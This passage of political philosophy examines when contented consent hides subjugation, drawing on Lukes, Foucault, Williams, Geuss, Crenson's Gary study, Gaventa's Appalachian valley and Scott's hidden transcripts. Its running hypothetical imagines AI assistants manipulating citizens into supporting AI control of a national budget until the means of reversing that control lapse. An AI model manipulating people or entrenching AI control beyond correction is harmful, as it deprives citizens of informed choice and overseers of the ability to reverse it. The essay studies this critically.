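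Charles Taylor, Nancy Fraser and Jürgen Habermas objected that Foucault condemned certain practices without giving any standard for doing so. Freyenhagen answers that Foucault gave one in a January 1984 interview, when he said that people should try to conduct their relations of power with "a minimum of domination". This answers the objection, but it leaves open how to tell when there is too much domination.

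Freyenhagen also separates states of domination from their *effects*, in which people accept power relations as if they were inevitable and fixed. In the budget case, the man who believes the change was bound to come may be showing such an effect. Part of his belief can be checked. If parliament had a workable plan in the third year for returning the money to ministers, he was wrong then to think that nothing could be done. By the fifth year he was closer to being right, because the means of reversal had lapsed and the arrangement really had become fixed.

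Foucault's approach is useful for finding out how a consensus formed when no one planned it. It is less useful for deciding whether people are subjugated, because being subjugated means being under another's power, and Foucault discourages us from looking for a single holder of that power.

### A fourth form of power

Tumin and Edelmann (2025), in *The Age of Pre-emptive Power*, argue that AI has added a "fourth face", pre-emptive power, to the three faces of power that Lukes described. An AI system predicts what is likely to happen and acts on the forecast, or prompts its users to act, before anyone has a decision to make. In a hospital, for example, a model may determine which patients look high-risk on a doctor's screen. The doctor still chooses whom to treat first, but the model has already narrowed the choice. Tumin and Edelmann attribute this power to whole socio-technical systems,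 which combine data, software, staff routines and rules.

Suppose the budget systems forecast anger in a town that is due to lose its hospital. They could keep the hospital open, or the assistants could spend the preceding months telling residents that small hospitals are dangerous. Either response would prevent a grievance, but the second would do so by changing what residents ask for instead of giving them what they would have asked for. Prediction can serve responsive government or manipulation, and calling both pre-emptive power would obscure the difference that matters most to the town.

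The older categories seem to cover these cases. Narrowing a doctor's options before she chooses is close to agenda control, and talking the town out of its hospital is Lukes's third dimension of power. AI adds speed and foresight, which make both harder to notice. A fourth form of power would have to secure people's compliance without changing their options, beliefs or wants, and none of Tumin and Edelmann's examples clearly does this.

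Their account also does not remove the need for a responsible party. They say that once such a system is running, people should ask who framed its objectives, chose its data, set its thresholds and designed the means of overriding it, as well as who decided and who remains accountable when it goes wrong. In the budget case, these would probably be people at the company or in the finance ministry.

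### Domination, misfortune or ordinary change

If citizens are under the power of an agent they cannot check, republicans will call the consensus domination whether or not it harms anyone. Lukes will call it domination only if the agent is human and the arrangement works against the citizens' interests. Critics can then accuse that agent, and a remedy would have to take power away from it, for example by breaking up the company or giving a public body authority over its assistants.

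If the arrangement harms the citizens but nobody could have prevented it, they have suffered a misfortune, like a town whose harbour has silted up. If an engineer then shows that the town can afford dredging and the council refuses to pay for it, Lukes would hold the council responsible from that point on. Similarly, the budget country's misfortune could become domination, without any change in the AI systems or in public opinion, if the government became able to restore the citizens' control and chose not to.

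If nobody holds the power and nobody is harmed, the consensus may be ordinary social change. People's wants always change under influences that nobody directs. Most men in Europe once wore hats outdoors, and the end of that custom was not subjugation. But a man who misses hats can buy one, whereas citizens who change their minds about the budget cannot get it back. This loss of the means to reverse the change is therefore the strongest reason to doubt that it was ordinary. It is also the part that an investigator could most easily trace to particular people, since a legal power usually lapses on a known date, and somebody had the authority to renew it.

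## Which ways of shaping wants count as subjugation?

Tracing a consensus to particular people does not show that anyone is subjugated. Parents teach their children to like vegetables and to feel ashamed of hitting a younger sister. Teachers, friends and novelists go on changing what people want for the rest of their lives. If every shaped want were a sign of subjugation, everyone would be subjugated, and calling the citizens in the budget case subjugated would not distinguish them from anyone else.

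Lukes quotes the philosopher Charles Taylor on the foods people learn to like as children. Taylor thinks it would be pointless to call this cultural influence domination, because it does not thwart any of their desires, purposes or interests.

But ordinary upbringing can still be harmful. The sociologist Barrington Moore, whom Lukes also quotes, complained that scholars attribute the survival of old values to inertia, when each generation has to learn them afresh. His list of the methods used to teach them includes bribes, newspapers and concentration camps, and ends with "stood up against a wall and shot, and sometimes even taught sociology".

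Suppose a kingdom's schools teach every child to read, and also teach that only the royal family is fit to govern. Most pupils dislike both lessons at six but are glad of them at thirty. A good test for subjugation should not count the reading lessons, and should at least raise a doubt about the royal ones. Philosophers have considered four criteria: whether the influence harms people, whether it manipulates them, whether it depends on hiding something from them, and whether a power has produced its own support.

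### Harm to people's interests

Lukes counts power over people's wants as domination when it works against their real interests. The royal family's supporters will say a stable monarchy serves everyone, while its opponents will say people have an interest in choosing their rulers. Lukes lets the people concerned decide what their real interests are, provided they can choose independently of the power in question.

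Bradshaw, the first critic to publish a reply to the 1974 essay, accused Lukes of using the Marxist idea of real interests "in a very non-Marxist way". Marxists could say what workers' real interests were because they had a theory of where history was taking the working class, and Lukes used the idea without that theory. Bradshaw also thought that imagining people without the influences that had formed them led towards a "ridiculously barren, asocial arena". A child who grew up under no influences would have no language, and so no political opinions.

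Lukes can fairly reply that he asks only for independence from one particular power. But even this condition gives the wrong answer about the reading lessons. A woman who never went to school might see no use in books because she does not know what she is missing, and we would not conclude that reading is against her real interests. What someone would want without A's influence shows how much A has changed her, but not that she was better off before. So the person who decides must be independent of A and also know what both lives are like.

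Former pupils can meet both conditions. They left school years ago and have since read other books and met people from republics. If they still think their teachers were right to make them learn the alphabet, their opinion carries weight.

Hardly anyone in the budget case is in that position. Before the assistants arrived, citizens could judge independently, but they had never lived with AI systems controlling public money. Now they have, but much of what they know about it comes from the assistants they consult every day. The few people who have never used an assistant come closest to meeting both conditions. But their judgment is doubtful too, because they may have avoided assistants out of distrust of AI, and most of their friends and relatives use one.

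Benton asked why Lukes takes the choices people would make under relative autonomy, rather than under any other imaginable condition, as the guide to their interests, since people also want different things when they are rested, rich or grieving. Considering what B would choose independently of A makes sense for testing whether A's power explains what B wants. It gives us less reason to think that B's independent choice would be good for her.

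Lukes's best evidence that people can sometimes judge for themselves comes from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. She found that members of women's development groups in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh quickly stopped seeing traditions of deference as good. These women had lived with the traditions and now had some independence from them. Lukes adds that the example is convincing only if nobody else was pressuring the members. A sceptic could ask whether the groups' organisers had replaced the husbands as the main influence, and could try to test this by comparing groups whose organisers held different views.

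Alternatively, we could decide what people's interests are by asking what every human being needs. Lukes discusses the capabilities approach of Nussbaum and Amartya Sen, who look for the abilities that a fully human life requires, such as reasoning about how to live. On this view, power dominates people when it restricts these abilities, whether or not they mind. Reading clearly adds to those abilities. The budget arrangement is harder to judge, because well-run hospitals may add more to what people can do than a say over spending would. People's interests can also conflict, as when the Christian believers Lukes mentions refuse life-saving treatment because they think it violates God's will. An observer who puts their health first settles that conflict differently than they would.

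Lukes also considered a simpler rule, that everyone has a real interest in her own autonomy, so anyone who controls her against her objections harms her. The idea attracted him, but he saw that it would count nearly all influence as power. Every teacher who makes a reluctant six-year-old learn the alphabet would be harming the child. The rule would also count the budget arrangement as harmless, because nobody there objects.

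### Reasons and manipulation

Critics who disagree about what people's real interests are might still agree about which methods of shaping wants are acceptable. Giving someone honest reasons respects her judgement, while manipulating her bypasses it. But both cause her to change her mind, which is why Lukes could not decide whether rational persuasion is a form of power. Dahl's measure of power, M, counts only how much an attempt at influence changes the chance of compliance, so it can be as high for a good teacher as for a swindler.

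Lazar and his fellow philosopher Claire Benn give a usable account of manipulation in their work on what they call Automated Influence, in which firms use AI to gather data about people and target them with messages or recommendations meant to change their behaviour. In their view, someone manipulates a person if he changes her behaviour by undermining her ability to choose what serves her goals, for instance by preying on her emotions, passing whims or mental shortcuts. He need not hide what he is doing, since a price of £9.99 can look much lower than £10 even to a shopper who knows why the shop chose it.

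Primary schools also rely on songs, gold stars and the fear of a teacher's disapproval, and a six-year-old cannot weigh the case for literacy. If only reasoned argument were acceptable, reading lessons would be unacceptable along with the royal ones. But reading lessons leave pupils better able to judge for themselves, and even to read books that criticise the school. By contrast, Lukes writes that domination can consist in stifling people's practical judgement, as authoritarian families, tyrannical schools and colonial governments have done. A royal lesson would do this if the teacher punished awkward questions. Similarly, an assistant might teach a citizen to read a spending table, or it might answer her questions so smoothly that she never learns to.

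To apply this line to the budget case, investigators would have to examine what the assistants told people. An assistant that played on a pensioner's fear of burglary to turn her against ministers would be manipulating her, but one that showed her accurate forecasts relevant to the choice would not. Harder cases fall in between, such as an assistant that makes only true statements but never mentions the year when the AI systems underpaid half the country's nurses. Barristers select their facts in the same way, but a jury is protected by also hearing a barrister from the other side, and citizens who hear only one assistant lack that protection.

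Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were poor at spotting inaccurate claims, so the citizens would probably not notice if an assistant invented its figures, and someone else would have to check them.

Benn and Lazar hold that manipulation is more serious when it is more likely to succeed and when the person ends up with a considerably worse choice. So the seriousness of the manipulation in the budget case depends partly on whether the arrangement is bad for people, which brings back the dispute about interests. A critic can show that the assistants manipulated the citizens without settling that dispute, but must settle it to show that the assistants gravely wronged them.

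Benn and Lazar found that targeted advertising has little effect on any one person. They were more concerned about "stochastic manipulation", their term for small effects on many people that add up to power over the whole group, as in Lazar's example of the evenly divided electorate. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversation with an AI system shifted opinion a good deal more than that, at least for a time. An individual citizen in the budget case might therefore have a stronger complaint than someone who saw an advertisement.

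Suspicion of manipulation also does damage. Benn and Lazar point out that citizens who believe others are being controlled have little reason to debate with them in good faith, even if the belief is exaggerated. In the budget country, the 10% who do not support the arrangement might stop arguing with their neighbours because they assume the neighbours are only repeating their assistants. The accusation of subjugation would then make it harder for anyone to change their mind, even if the assistants had been honest.

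### Beliefs that depend on concealment

Benn and Lazar also observe that some persuasion works only while people do not know about it. Someone who learned that a seller had profiled her weak points and written the message to fit them would very probably refuse to buy. This suggests asking whether people would keep a belief if they knew how they had come by it. The philosopher Raymond Geuss set out this test in *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981), a study of the Frankfurt School, a group of German social theorists that included Theodor Adorno and Jürgen Habermas.

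The people concerned set the standard by deciding which ways of acquiring a belief they can accept. Suppose a man believes that his late father was a war hero, then discovers that his mother made up the story to comfort him. He will probably give up the belief. His sister believes that smoking causes cancer because a teacher told her so at school. She knows that is why she believes it, and it does not trouble her.

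Adults who remember their reading lessons still want to read. But some former pupils might lose their respect for the royal family if they learned that the palace had written their history textbook and left out a famine. Others might decide that the family had governed well since the famine. Their loyalty would then pass the test, but that would not excuse the textbook.

The philosopher Michael Rosen, in *On Voluntary Servitude and the Theory of Ideology*, accepts the familiar objection that a dubious origin cannot disprove a belief. He imagines a society without scientific astronomy that believes the earth goes round the sun only because it identifies the sun with its ruler and the earth with his subjects. The belief is true, but its holders have no good reason for it. Where neither logic nor evidence settles a question, though, Rosen thinks it reasonable to consider why someone holds a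 belief. If her only reason is that it cheers her up, she ought to distrust it.

In the variant of the budget case where a court opens the firms' records, the country could run a version of Geuss's test. If support fell from 90% to 55% after every household read about the tuning, about 35 points of the consensus would have depended on people not knowing. If support stayed at 90%, a critic who had agreed to the test should withdraw the charge that the consensus depended on concealment.

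Neither result would be fully reliable. People who learn they were tricked are often angry, and may reject something they would have been wise to keep, as when a patient stops taking a useful medicine because her doctor lied about its price. Pride can lead others to keep what they were tricked into wanting, since few people like to admit they were fooled. In the original case, where there are no court records, nobody would know what to disclose. If a critic told the citizens that their assistants had misled them, and the firms said that good results had persuaded them, the citizens' answers would depend on which account they believed. An investigator therefore has to establish the true history before running the test.

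People may also keep a want when they know exactly where it came from. Lukes quotes the philosopher Susan Bordo on women who diet or have cosmetic surgery. Bordo denies that they are "cultural dopes", because many of them know how the pressure to be thin works and know that their income and happiness may depend on giving in to it. Such a woman would pass Geuss's test, even though she wants to be thin because other people have power over her career. A hospital director who praises the budget systems because her funding may depend on it is in much the same position. Concealment is a good sign that something is wrong with how a want arose, but people can also be subject to power that is exercised openly.

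### Support that the power itself produced

Max Weber used the word "domination" for rule that people obey because they recognise it as legitimate, whether or not it harms them. The political scientist Ian Shapiro uses it only for illegitimate power. Lukes thinks neither usage can deal with rulers who shape beliefs. If power is legitimate whenever people think it is, a ruler can make his own power legitimate by teaching people to think so.

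The philosopher Bernard Williams proposed, in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), published after his death, that when people accept a coercive power's justification for its rule, their acceptance does not count in the power's favour if the power itself produced it. A jury reasons in a similar way when it learns that the defendant paid a witness. The witness may be telling the truth and the defendant may be innocent, but the jury can no longer use the testimony as evidence of innocence.

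Applying the principle does not require a theory of people's real interests, because it concerns what their acceptance can prove, not what is good for them. Observers who disagree about what the citizens need can still agree that 90% approval is no defence of the budget arrangement if the arrangement produced the approval. They can also accept that the nurse's satisfaction is sincere.

Williams's principle removes only one argument for a power. Defenders of the AI systems could still point to shorter hospital queues, provided that someone independent had measured them. To conclude that the citizens are subjugated, a critic would have to show something more, such as that they can no longer take back control of the budget.

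Schooling shows how widely the principle applies. The royal family runs the schools that teach loyalty to it, so former pupils' loyalty is no evidence that the family deserves to rule. But democracies also teach schoolchildren that democracy is good, and most adults who approve of compulsory schooling went through it themselves. Their approval is weaker evidence than it seems, which is acceptable as long as there are other arguments. Adults who learned to read late in life can say whether it was worth the trouble. In democracies, critics publish freely and voters regularly remove governments, which makes it less likely that the current government produced its own support.

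The answer then depends on what counts as having "produced" the acceptance, which Williams saw as the main difficulty. A critic first has to show that the power people accept is the same one that persuaded them to accept it. This is easy if one company runs the budget systems and also supplies the assistants. If independent firms with no stake in the budget supply the assistants, the support came from someone other than the power being accepted, though it might still be the result of manipulation.

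An arrangement can also produce support without persuading anyone. People often adjust their wants to what seems possible, forming what theorists call *adaptive preferences*. If support for AI control rose mainly after citizens lost the means to reverse it, some may have come to like the arrangement because they could no longer change it. Williams's principle would discount that support too, even if the assistants had never mentioned AI control.

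The critic must also estimate how much of the support the power produced, because the same principle can lead to different conclusions depending on the evidence about causes. Suppose that 65% of citizens would have backed the arrangement if the assistants had been neutral. The assistants' slant then accounts for 25 of the 90 points of support, and a defender could say that the arrangement would have had a clear majority anyway. If the figure without the slant is 50%, as in the neighbouring country, the slant accounts for all the growth in support since the start, and the defender can no longer make that argument.

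### Whether societies produce the beliefs they need

The fact that an arrangement benefits from people's approval does not show that it caused the approval. Rosen thinks the theory of ideology makes this mistaken inference. The theory, which he traces to Karl Marx, is meant to explain why badly treated people so seldom rebel. It claims that oppressive societies are full of false consciousness, meaning mistaken beliefs and values that help to keep people in their place, and that this false consciousness exists because those societies need it to survive.

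Rosen does not object in principle to calling beliefs false or values defective, but he doubts that societies produce what they need. A biologist can say that giraffes have long necks because long necks help them reach leaves, since natural selection explains how individual giraffes came to have them. Rosen knows of no comparable explanation for beliefs. It is easy to see why rulers would form ideas that suit their interests, but much harder to see why the people harmed by those ideas would adopt them.

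According to Rosen, Marxists can fall back on an argument that skips this explanation. They can argue that capitalist societies are oppressive and their members accept them, so the members must suffer from false consciousness, which the society must have caused. Rosen finds the later steps highly dubious even if capitalist societies are oppressive. A critic could argue in the same way that AI control of the budget is bad and people like it, so someone must have deceived them, and the AI systems must be responsible. This argument would provide no evidence about the assistants.

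People may also put up with a power they do not accept. Rosen compares them to hostages held by a lone gunman, who know that together they could overpower him but have no way to coordinate. Lukes reprints the sociologist Charles Tilly's list of explanations for obedience, which includes secret resistance, rewards for compliance, and what people would lose by rebelling. Only some of the explanations on the list involve people's beliefs. The others, like Rosen's, explain silence better than approval. Hostages obey, but they do not usually say in private that they approve of the gunman. The retired nurse does tell a pollster in private that the AI systems are doing a good job, so the critic and the defender both have to explain her opinion as well as her obedience.

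A critic can sometimes meet Rosen's demand for a mechanism. Suppose the finance ministry buys assistants for schools and libraries, and each year renews its contract with the firm whose users are happiest with the budget arrangement. Assistants that favour AI control would gradually replace the others, even if no official or engineer meant to slant them. This would work like natural selection, and an investigator could look for evidence of it in the contracts. If the ministry chose firms on price alone, the critic would have to find another mechanism or drop the claim.

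Rosen adds that widespread illusions have to work well enough to survive. In a passage that Lukes quotes, the political scientist Adam Przeworski goes further and denies that mass delusions can last, because an ideology has to express people's interests to guide their daily lives. If he is right, five years of contentment are some evidence that the budget arrangement serves the citizens tolerably well. But in a note, Lukes cites the economist Joseph Schumpeter's answer to the saying that you can't fool all the people all the time. Schumpeter replied that fooling them briefly may be enough, because what happens in the short run can permanently change the course of events. The assistants would then have had to mislead the citizens only until the means of taking back the budget lapsed.

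### The charge of paternalism

Each of these ways of drawing the line allows an outsider to doubt what a contented person's approval is worth, and critics find that condescending. The political scientist Colin Hay, in a passage that Lukes quotes, complained that the idea of false consciousness treats ordinary people as ideological dupes whose genuine interests an academic can see from an "ivory tower". Lukes replied that by false consciousness he means the result of a power to mislead, which includes censorship and disinformation, and that this power's effects are always partial. Nobody needs superior wisdom to see that such a power exists. A mechanic can notice that someone has wound back the mileage on a used car, and so know something the buyer does not, without having any view about whether she ought to own a car.

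Rosen also defends the critic. People constantly judge that they themselves were wrong to think or feel something, so the idea that a person can be mistaken about such things is not an insult invented by outsiders. But he grants that nobody's position guarantees that they are right, and that anyone who judges others to be mistaken has a special duty to justify that judgement.

Berlin's warning applies most directly to the test of harm, because a party that wanted to overrule the 90% could use that test to claim it knew their real interests. A finding of manipulation would help the party less, because it concerns how the persuaders behaved and leaves open what the public should want. Geuss's test lets the citizens decide, but a critic could abuse it by insisting, whenever the citizens kept their view, that they did not yet understand how they came to hold it.

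Even if the citizens' approval cannot justify AI control, Williams's principle gives the party no authority to rule instead. If the party took over and retuned the assistants to praise it, the resulting support would not justify its rule, for the same reason. But the principle does leave the country without a reliable way of knowing what its citizens would agree to, and someone has to run the budget until it finds one. An interim government that had to give up power on a fixed date would be harder to accuse of paternalism than one that promised to stay until the public was ready.

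Pluralists and liberals object that people who see subjugation behind contentment treat silence as proof of it, decide for others what their interests are, have no comparison with what would otherwise have happened, and take denials as confirmation. The four ways of deciding what counts as subjugation avoid different objections.

| Where the line falls | What the critic must establish | Complaints avoided | Complaints that remain |
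|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to interests | The arrangement makes people worse off by a standard that the critic has stated in advance, and power over their wants keeps them in it | Silence | Interests, the missing comparison, and denial if the critic overrules what people say |
| Manipulation | Someone misled people or exploited weaknesses in their judgement, and this changed what they want | Silence and denial, because records of the conversations can count for or against the charge, and interests, unless the critic also calls the manipulation a grave wrong | The missing comparison |
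| Concealment | People would give up the view if they knew how they came by it | Silence and interests; also denial, if the critic accepts what people say after the disclosure, and the missing comparison, if the disclosure really takes place | All but silence and interests, if nobody makes the disclosure |
| Circular support | The power that people accept produced their acceptance, and produced enough of it to matter | Silence, interests and denial | The missing comparison |

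## How researchers have tested for power behind consent

Whichever standard critics adopt, they usually have to show what people would have wanted without the power they blame. Nobody can observe that directly, so field researchers have looked for similar people outside the power's reach, periods when it weakened, and things people said when the powerful could not hear them. The best-known studies date from the 1970s to 1990 and concern steel towns, a mining valley, and peasants and slaves.

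### Dirty air in two steel towns

Polsby doubted that anyone could study things that do not happen. In a passage that Lukes quotes, he pointed out that every event in a city has infinitely many alternatives, and he thought outsiders should not single out ones that the residents did not care about. In 1950, for example, the steel town of Gary, Indiana, had not acted against its dirty air, but there were countless other things it had not acted against either.

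In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), Crenson asked why many American cities had failed to make air pollution a political issue. He first checked whether the dirtiest cities, or cities with particular kinds of residents, had acted sooner, and found that these differences could not explain the whole pattern. He then compared Gary with neighbouring East Chicago, which was equally polluted and had a similar population. East Chicago took action in 1949, but Gary waited until 1962. The comparison answers Polsby because it gives a reason to choose one missing event in Gary, the action its neighbour took thirteen years earlier.

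When East Chicago passed its air pollution law, it had several steel companies and no strong party organisation. Gary had a strong party organisation and one dominant company, US Steel, which had built the town and brought its prosperity. Crenson argued that for a long time nobody in Gary raised the issue because people expected the company to object. When campaigners raised it, US Steel's executives avoided taking sides. One campaigner recalled that the executives would agree that air pollution was terrible "and pat you on the head", and he thought an open fight might have achieved something. The issue finally emerged largely because the federal or state government threatened to act. Even then US Steel influenced the content of the law without openly taking part in the debate.

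Wolfinger's Seattle example showed that reputation is poor evidence of who wins. Crenson, however, thought that US Steel's reputation itself caused the silence, because people who are sure they will lose do not start a fight.

He tested this idea using interviews with political leaders in 51 cities, and found that air pollution tended not to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power. Strong local parties generally held the issue back too, because clean air benefits everyone a little and gives a party no favours to hand out to particular people. But where industry had a reputation for power, a strong party made the issue more likely to come up, because the party could use it to bargain for industry's support. Gary had both a strong party and a company with a reputation for power, US Steel. If Gary fitted this pattern, its party should have helped the campaigners, and US Steel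 would account for most of the delay.

Lukes admired Crenson's study because it met both of his requirements. It gave good reason to think the people of Gary would otherwise have wanted clean air, and it identified how US Steel kept that want from having any effect. Lukes also placed it on the borderline between agenda control and the third dimension of power. Crenson suggested that local institutions can "stunt the political consciousness of the local public" by preventing minority opinions from growing into majorities. This is a claim about how people come to want things, but Crenson had interviewed political leaders, who are not the best source on what steelworkers wanted. Campaigners in Gary certainly had a grievance, so the study is stronger evidence of agenda control than of anyone shaping what people wanted.

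### Jobs or clean air

The people of Gary may have wanted clean air but wanted jobs more. Lukes allowed for this when he praised the study, saying he expected people to prefer not to be poisoned, assuming that "pollution control does not necessarily mean unemployment". If that assumption is wrong, we don't know what the residents would have chosen had US Steel been less powerful.

The comparison with East Chicago does not remove the difficulty. Suppose that every steelworker in both cities would accept a 2% risk of losing his job in return for clean air, but not a 10% risk. A clean-air law might carry a 2% risk in East Chicago, where a man who loses one steel job might find another across town, and a 10% risk in Gary, where one company dominates. East Chicago would then act and Gary would not, even though the workers in both cities want the same things and nobody has shaped their wants. Across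 the 51 cities, Crenson found that those preoccupied with business development tended to ignore dirty air, and he used this against the pluralist belief that issues rise and fall independently. But the finding fits equally well with residents putting their wages first.

In *Steel Mills Can Steal From the Least Powerful*, the Sierra Club, an environmental campaign group, says people in places like Gary still have to choose between their health and "jobs that pay for groceries". This is weak evidence about the 1950s, but it suggests that Crenson's critics did not invent the choice.

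Two things count against the reply. First, a bargain needs terms, and US Steel never offered any. If the executives had said that a clean-air law would eliminate 500 jobs, residents could have decided whether cleaner air was worth the loss, or whether the company was bluffing. Because the executives only nodded, residents had to guess. Second, the reply doesn't show that the company had no power over residents. If people keep quiet because they fear what their employer might do, the employer has power over them, even if their wants are entirely their own. The reply does undermine the claim that US Steel had power over what people *wanted*.

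An investigator could also find out whether the laws of 1949 and 1962 cost any jobs, and whether residents had expected them to. If residents feared heavy losses and none came, the next step would be to find out who had encouraged the fear.

There may also be explanations that have little to do with industry. Szymanski (2025), in *Air Pollution Control in New Jersey and Ohio*, compares two heavily industrialised and densely populated states, both worried about staying competitive. Ohio was a pioneer of air pollution control, but it fell far behind New Jersey after the Second World War. Szymanski examines the role of institutional legacies, the agencies and habits that each state had inherited from earlier governments. Her study does not contradict Crenson's, because she compares the controls that states built, while he asked why an issue came up at all. But anyone repeating his comparison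 should check whether East Chicago already had officials whose job was to deal with smoke.

### A valley that one company owned

In *Power and Powerlessness* (1980), Gaventa followed the Clear Fork Valley, in the mountains where Kentucky meets Tennessee, through several decades. A multinational corporation called the American Association held most of the valley's land and coal, according to *Extending Gaventa*, a conference paper that rereads the book using Foucault. In *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley*, Gaventa (2018) recalls that he began by asking why people stay quiet where glaring inequality might lead one to expect an upheaval, and what has to change before they rebel.

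He described, in chronological order, how industrial power shaped a "company valley", how protest rose there and was put down between 1929 and 1933, and how people later behaved in local elections and in a movement to reform the miners' union. The order matters because people who once protested cannot have been content all along. A researcher who arrived in the 1970s and saw only the silence might have thought the valley had always been that way.

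Knowt's *Power and Powerlessness*, a set of unsigned study notes on Gaventa's opening chapter, describes the mechanism he proposed. Each defeat teaches people to expect the next one, so they stop trying. The powerful no longer have to fight them, and can put that effort into making challenges harder and spreading the idea that their position is normal. For example, if a tenant complains about his roof and receives an eviction notice, his neighbours may stop complaining. Twenty years later, their children may assume that tenants mend their own roofs, though the children have never been threatened and may not know that anyone ever complained. The open conflict has turned into agenda control and then into a shared belief. This account is more plausible than one in which a company puts beliefs directly into people's heads, and a historian can look for each step.

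According to the notes, Gaventa also said when he would give up the claim that power lies behind people's quiet. The researcher looks for processes that link what the powerful say and do to what the powerless believe, and compares similarly deprived groups who face different power relations. If the evidence supports neither such a process nor a claim about what people would otherwise have done, the researcher should accept that the quiet may reflect a genuine consensus. Lukes was less strict, because he held that being unable to show that someone used power does not prove that nobody did. Gaventa's rule is better because it specifies when a critic should drop the claim.

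Other explanations of the quiet remain possible. People in the valley were poor and had little education, and organising a protest takes time and money. Bush (2006), in *Faith, Power, and Conflict*, studied another part of the Kentucky coalfield, Harlan County, where the miners' union struggled in the 1930s to establish itself permanently. Early accounts, she writes, blamed first the mine operators' association, and then miners who saw little need for a union when work was plentiful. Such miners would have been satisfied with the coal industry, but just as quiet as men whom the operators had frightened or misled.

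The company's hold later weakened, but this did not provide a clean test. Gaventa reported in 2018 that underground mining had largely disappeared and that ownership of the minerals seemed to have passed from British to American to Chinese hands, although complex financial arrangements hid the real owners. In *Power and Just Transitions*, Gaventa and Schwartzman (2026) return to the valley after coal's decline and find that new forms of power emerged while old ones remained. Benton had raised this possibility when he asked whether a third party might take A's place as soon as A's power over B ended.

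Some resistance began while mining companies still dominated local communities. Two large organisations, one in Tennessee and one in Kentucky, grew out of small groups in such communities and fought destructive mining and unequal taxes. Both began with research in which activists documented who owned the land. This suggests that some people had stayed quiet partly because they did not know the facts. But those who joined may already have been angry and needed only a shared cause.

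Over the same period the valley's voting changed completely. When Gaventa first worked there, many homes had pictures of Franklin Roosevelt, John Kennedy and the union leader John L. Lewis on the walls. The valley shifted to the Republicans in 2008 and 2012, and in 2016 about 80% of voters in its four counties chose Donald Trump. An observer who looked only at presidential elections could call these people submissive, while one who looked only at the campaigns against mining could call them rebels. Gaventa thinks both descriptions are true of the area but admits he is puzzled by how they fit together. This means that neither a vote nor a protest reliably measures whether "the people" consent.

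### When control loosens

Gaventa's study of the valley shows how hard it is to find a moment when power has stopped operating. Lukes had relied on such moments in 1974, citing the Catholic Church's losses during the French Revolution and the reaction of Czechs in 1968. He took the idea from Gramsci, who thought a subordinate group could hold two conceptions of the world, one borrowed from its superiors and professed in normal times, and another that appears "occasionally and in flashes" when the group acts for itself. By this reasoning, people's actions in a crisis can reveal views they don't express in everyday life.

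People who speak out as soon as a censor retreats probably held their opinions all along, so the Czech reaction is better evidence that the state had frightened people than that it had formed their wants. The Church is a better example of formed wants. Gramsci thought it kept its community together by tirelessly repeating its arguments and by maintaining a body of intellectuals to give the faith dignity. If people drifted away once the priests had gone, their belief had depended on this constant effort. But the revolution that interrupted the priests' work also put pressure on believers, so some who left may have been afraid to stay.

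How quickly people change their stated views therefore helps to distinguish fear from belief. People who were hiding their opinions can reveal them within days, but people who sincerely held a belief usually need longer to lose it. This is only a rough guide, because a frightened person may wait a year to be sure that the old rulers are not coming back.

Chances to escape raise a similar problem, because an opportunity can change what people want as well as reveal it. Lukes reports Srinivas's finding that the low castes who took up Brahmin customs had usually become richer first. They may have had the ambition for generations but lacked the money to act on it, or the money may have created the ambition. Lukes also suggested examining how universal suffrage affected lower castes' acceptance of hierarchy. That evidence would be ambiguous too, because politicians who want a group's votes have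 an incentive to tell its members that they deserve better.

Lukes specified that people respond to opportunities they *perceive*. That is sensible, but if people ignore an opportunity, a critic can say that they had not noticed it. To prevent this, a researcher should establish that people know about an opportunity before observing whether they take it.

### Dissent out of earshot

Moments when power loosens are rare, but James Scott found that subordinate people often express what they think without waiting for one. His early work concerned peasants, including those of a Malaysian village he called Sedaka. In an article on everyday resistance, he argued that observers ignore political acts such as foot-dragging and false compliance because nobody declares them openly and they do not look like collective action. A labourer who works slowly whenever the landlord turns his back expresses an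 opinion about his wages without making a demand. *James Scott*, an online essay about his work, reports that Sedaka's poorer peasants argued with the richer ones over who was really rich and who was stingy, and that Scott saw their everyday resistance as a rejection of the rich villagers' ideas.

Scott generalised the argument in *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990). He distinguished the *public transcript*, what subordinates and their superiors say and do in front of each other, from the *hidden transcript*, what subordinates say among themselves in slave quarters, taverns and secret religious meetings. Some dissent also appears publicly in disguise, as rumours, jokes, folktales and songs. An Ethiopian proverb at the front of the book describes a wise peasant who, when the great lord passes, "bows deeply and silently farts". Historians mostly have records of public behaviour,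 such as the bow.

Scott distinguished two theories of why people comply, both versions of false consciousness. In the "thick" version, subordinates consent because they believe in the values that justify their position. In the "thin" version, they are resigned to the social order because they think it is natural and inevitable. For example, a tenant farmer who gives half of his harvest to a landlord may think the landlord deserves it, as in the thick version. In the thin version, he sees the arrangement as inevitable, like winter following autumn, and does not consider whether the landlord deserves his share.

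Scott thought the evidence was against the strong version, especially under slavery, serfdom and untouchability, where rulers hardly pretended to ask for consent. He also rejected the weak version. C4SS, an anarchist think tank, quotes his argument that people who know of no other social arrangement do not automatically come to see the present one as natural, "however hated that present may be". A serf who has never seen a country without lords can still imagine changing places with his lord, or having no lords at all. Scott added that slaves and peasants have rebelled fairly often and almost always failed. If they misjudged their situation, they were too hopeful, whereas the theory of resignation predicts that they would be too pessimistic.

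The argument from rebellions is weaker than the argument from imagination. Revolts leave more records than villages where nobody rebelled for centuries. Rebellion could also be common across a continent even if most people in most generations thought it pointless.

Scott also criticised Gaventa directly. In the passage Gaventa quotes, Scott says that researchers need to explain why subordinate groups so often act as if they could win, not "the miasma of power and thralldom". Gaventa calls this one of the most useful criticisms of his book and grants that he may have missed resistance that people hid from researchers like him. He now thinks that researchers who ask why people are quiet may overlook resistance, while those who ask why people resist may exaggerate how much small local actions achieve.

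### How private dissent refutes the radical view

Scott opposed theories like Lukes's, but he also made them easier to test. If power has shaped what tenants want, they should approve of the landlord in the tavern as well as in his hallway. If they curse him in the tavern, he has not shaped their wants, at least about himself, and the claim about the third dimension of power is false in their case.

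The landlord may still be at fault, however. A critic who called the tenants subjugated could be right that they are but wrong about the cause, which would be coercion or something close to it. The cause matters to anyone who wants to help, because frightened tenants already know that the landlord exploits them and need protection from eviction, not a pamphlet explaining the exploitation.

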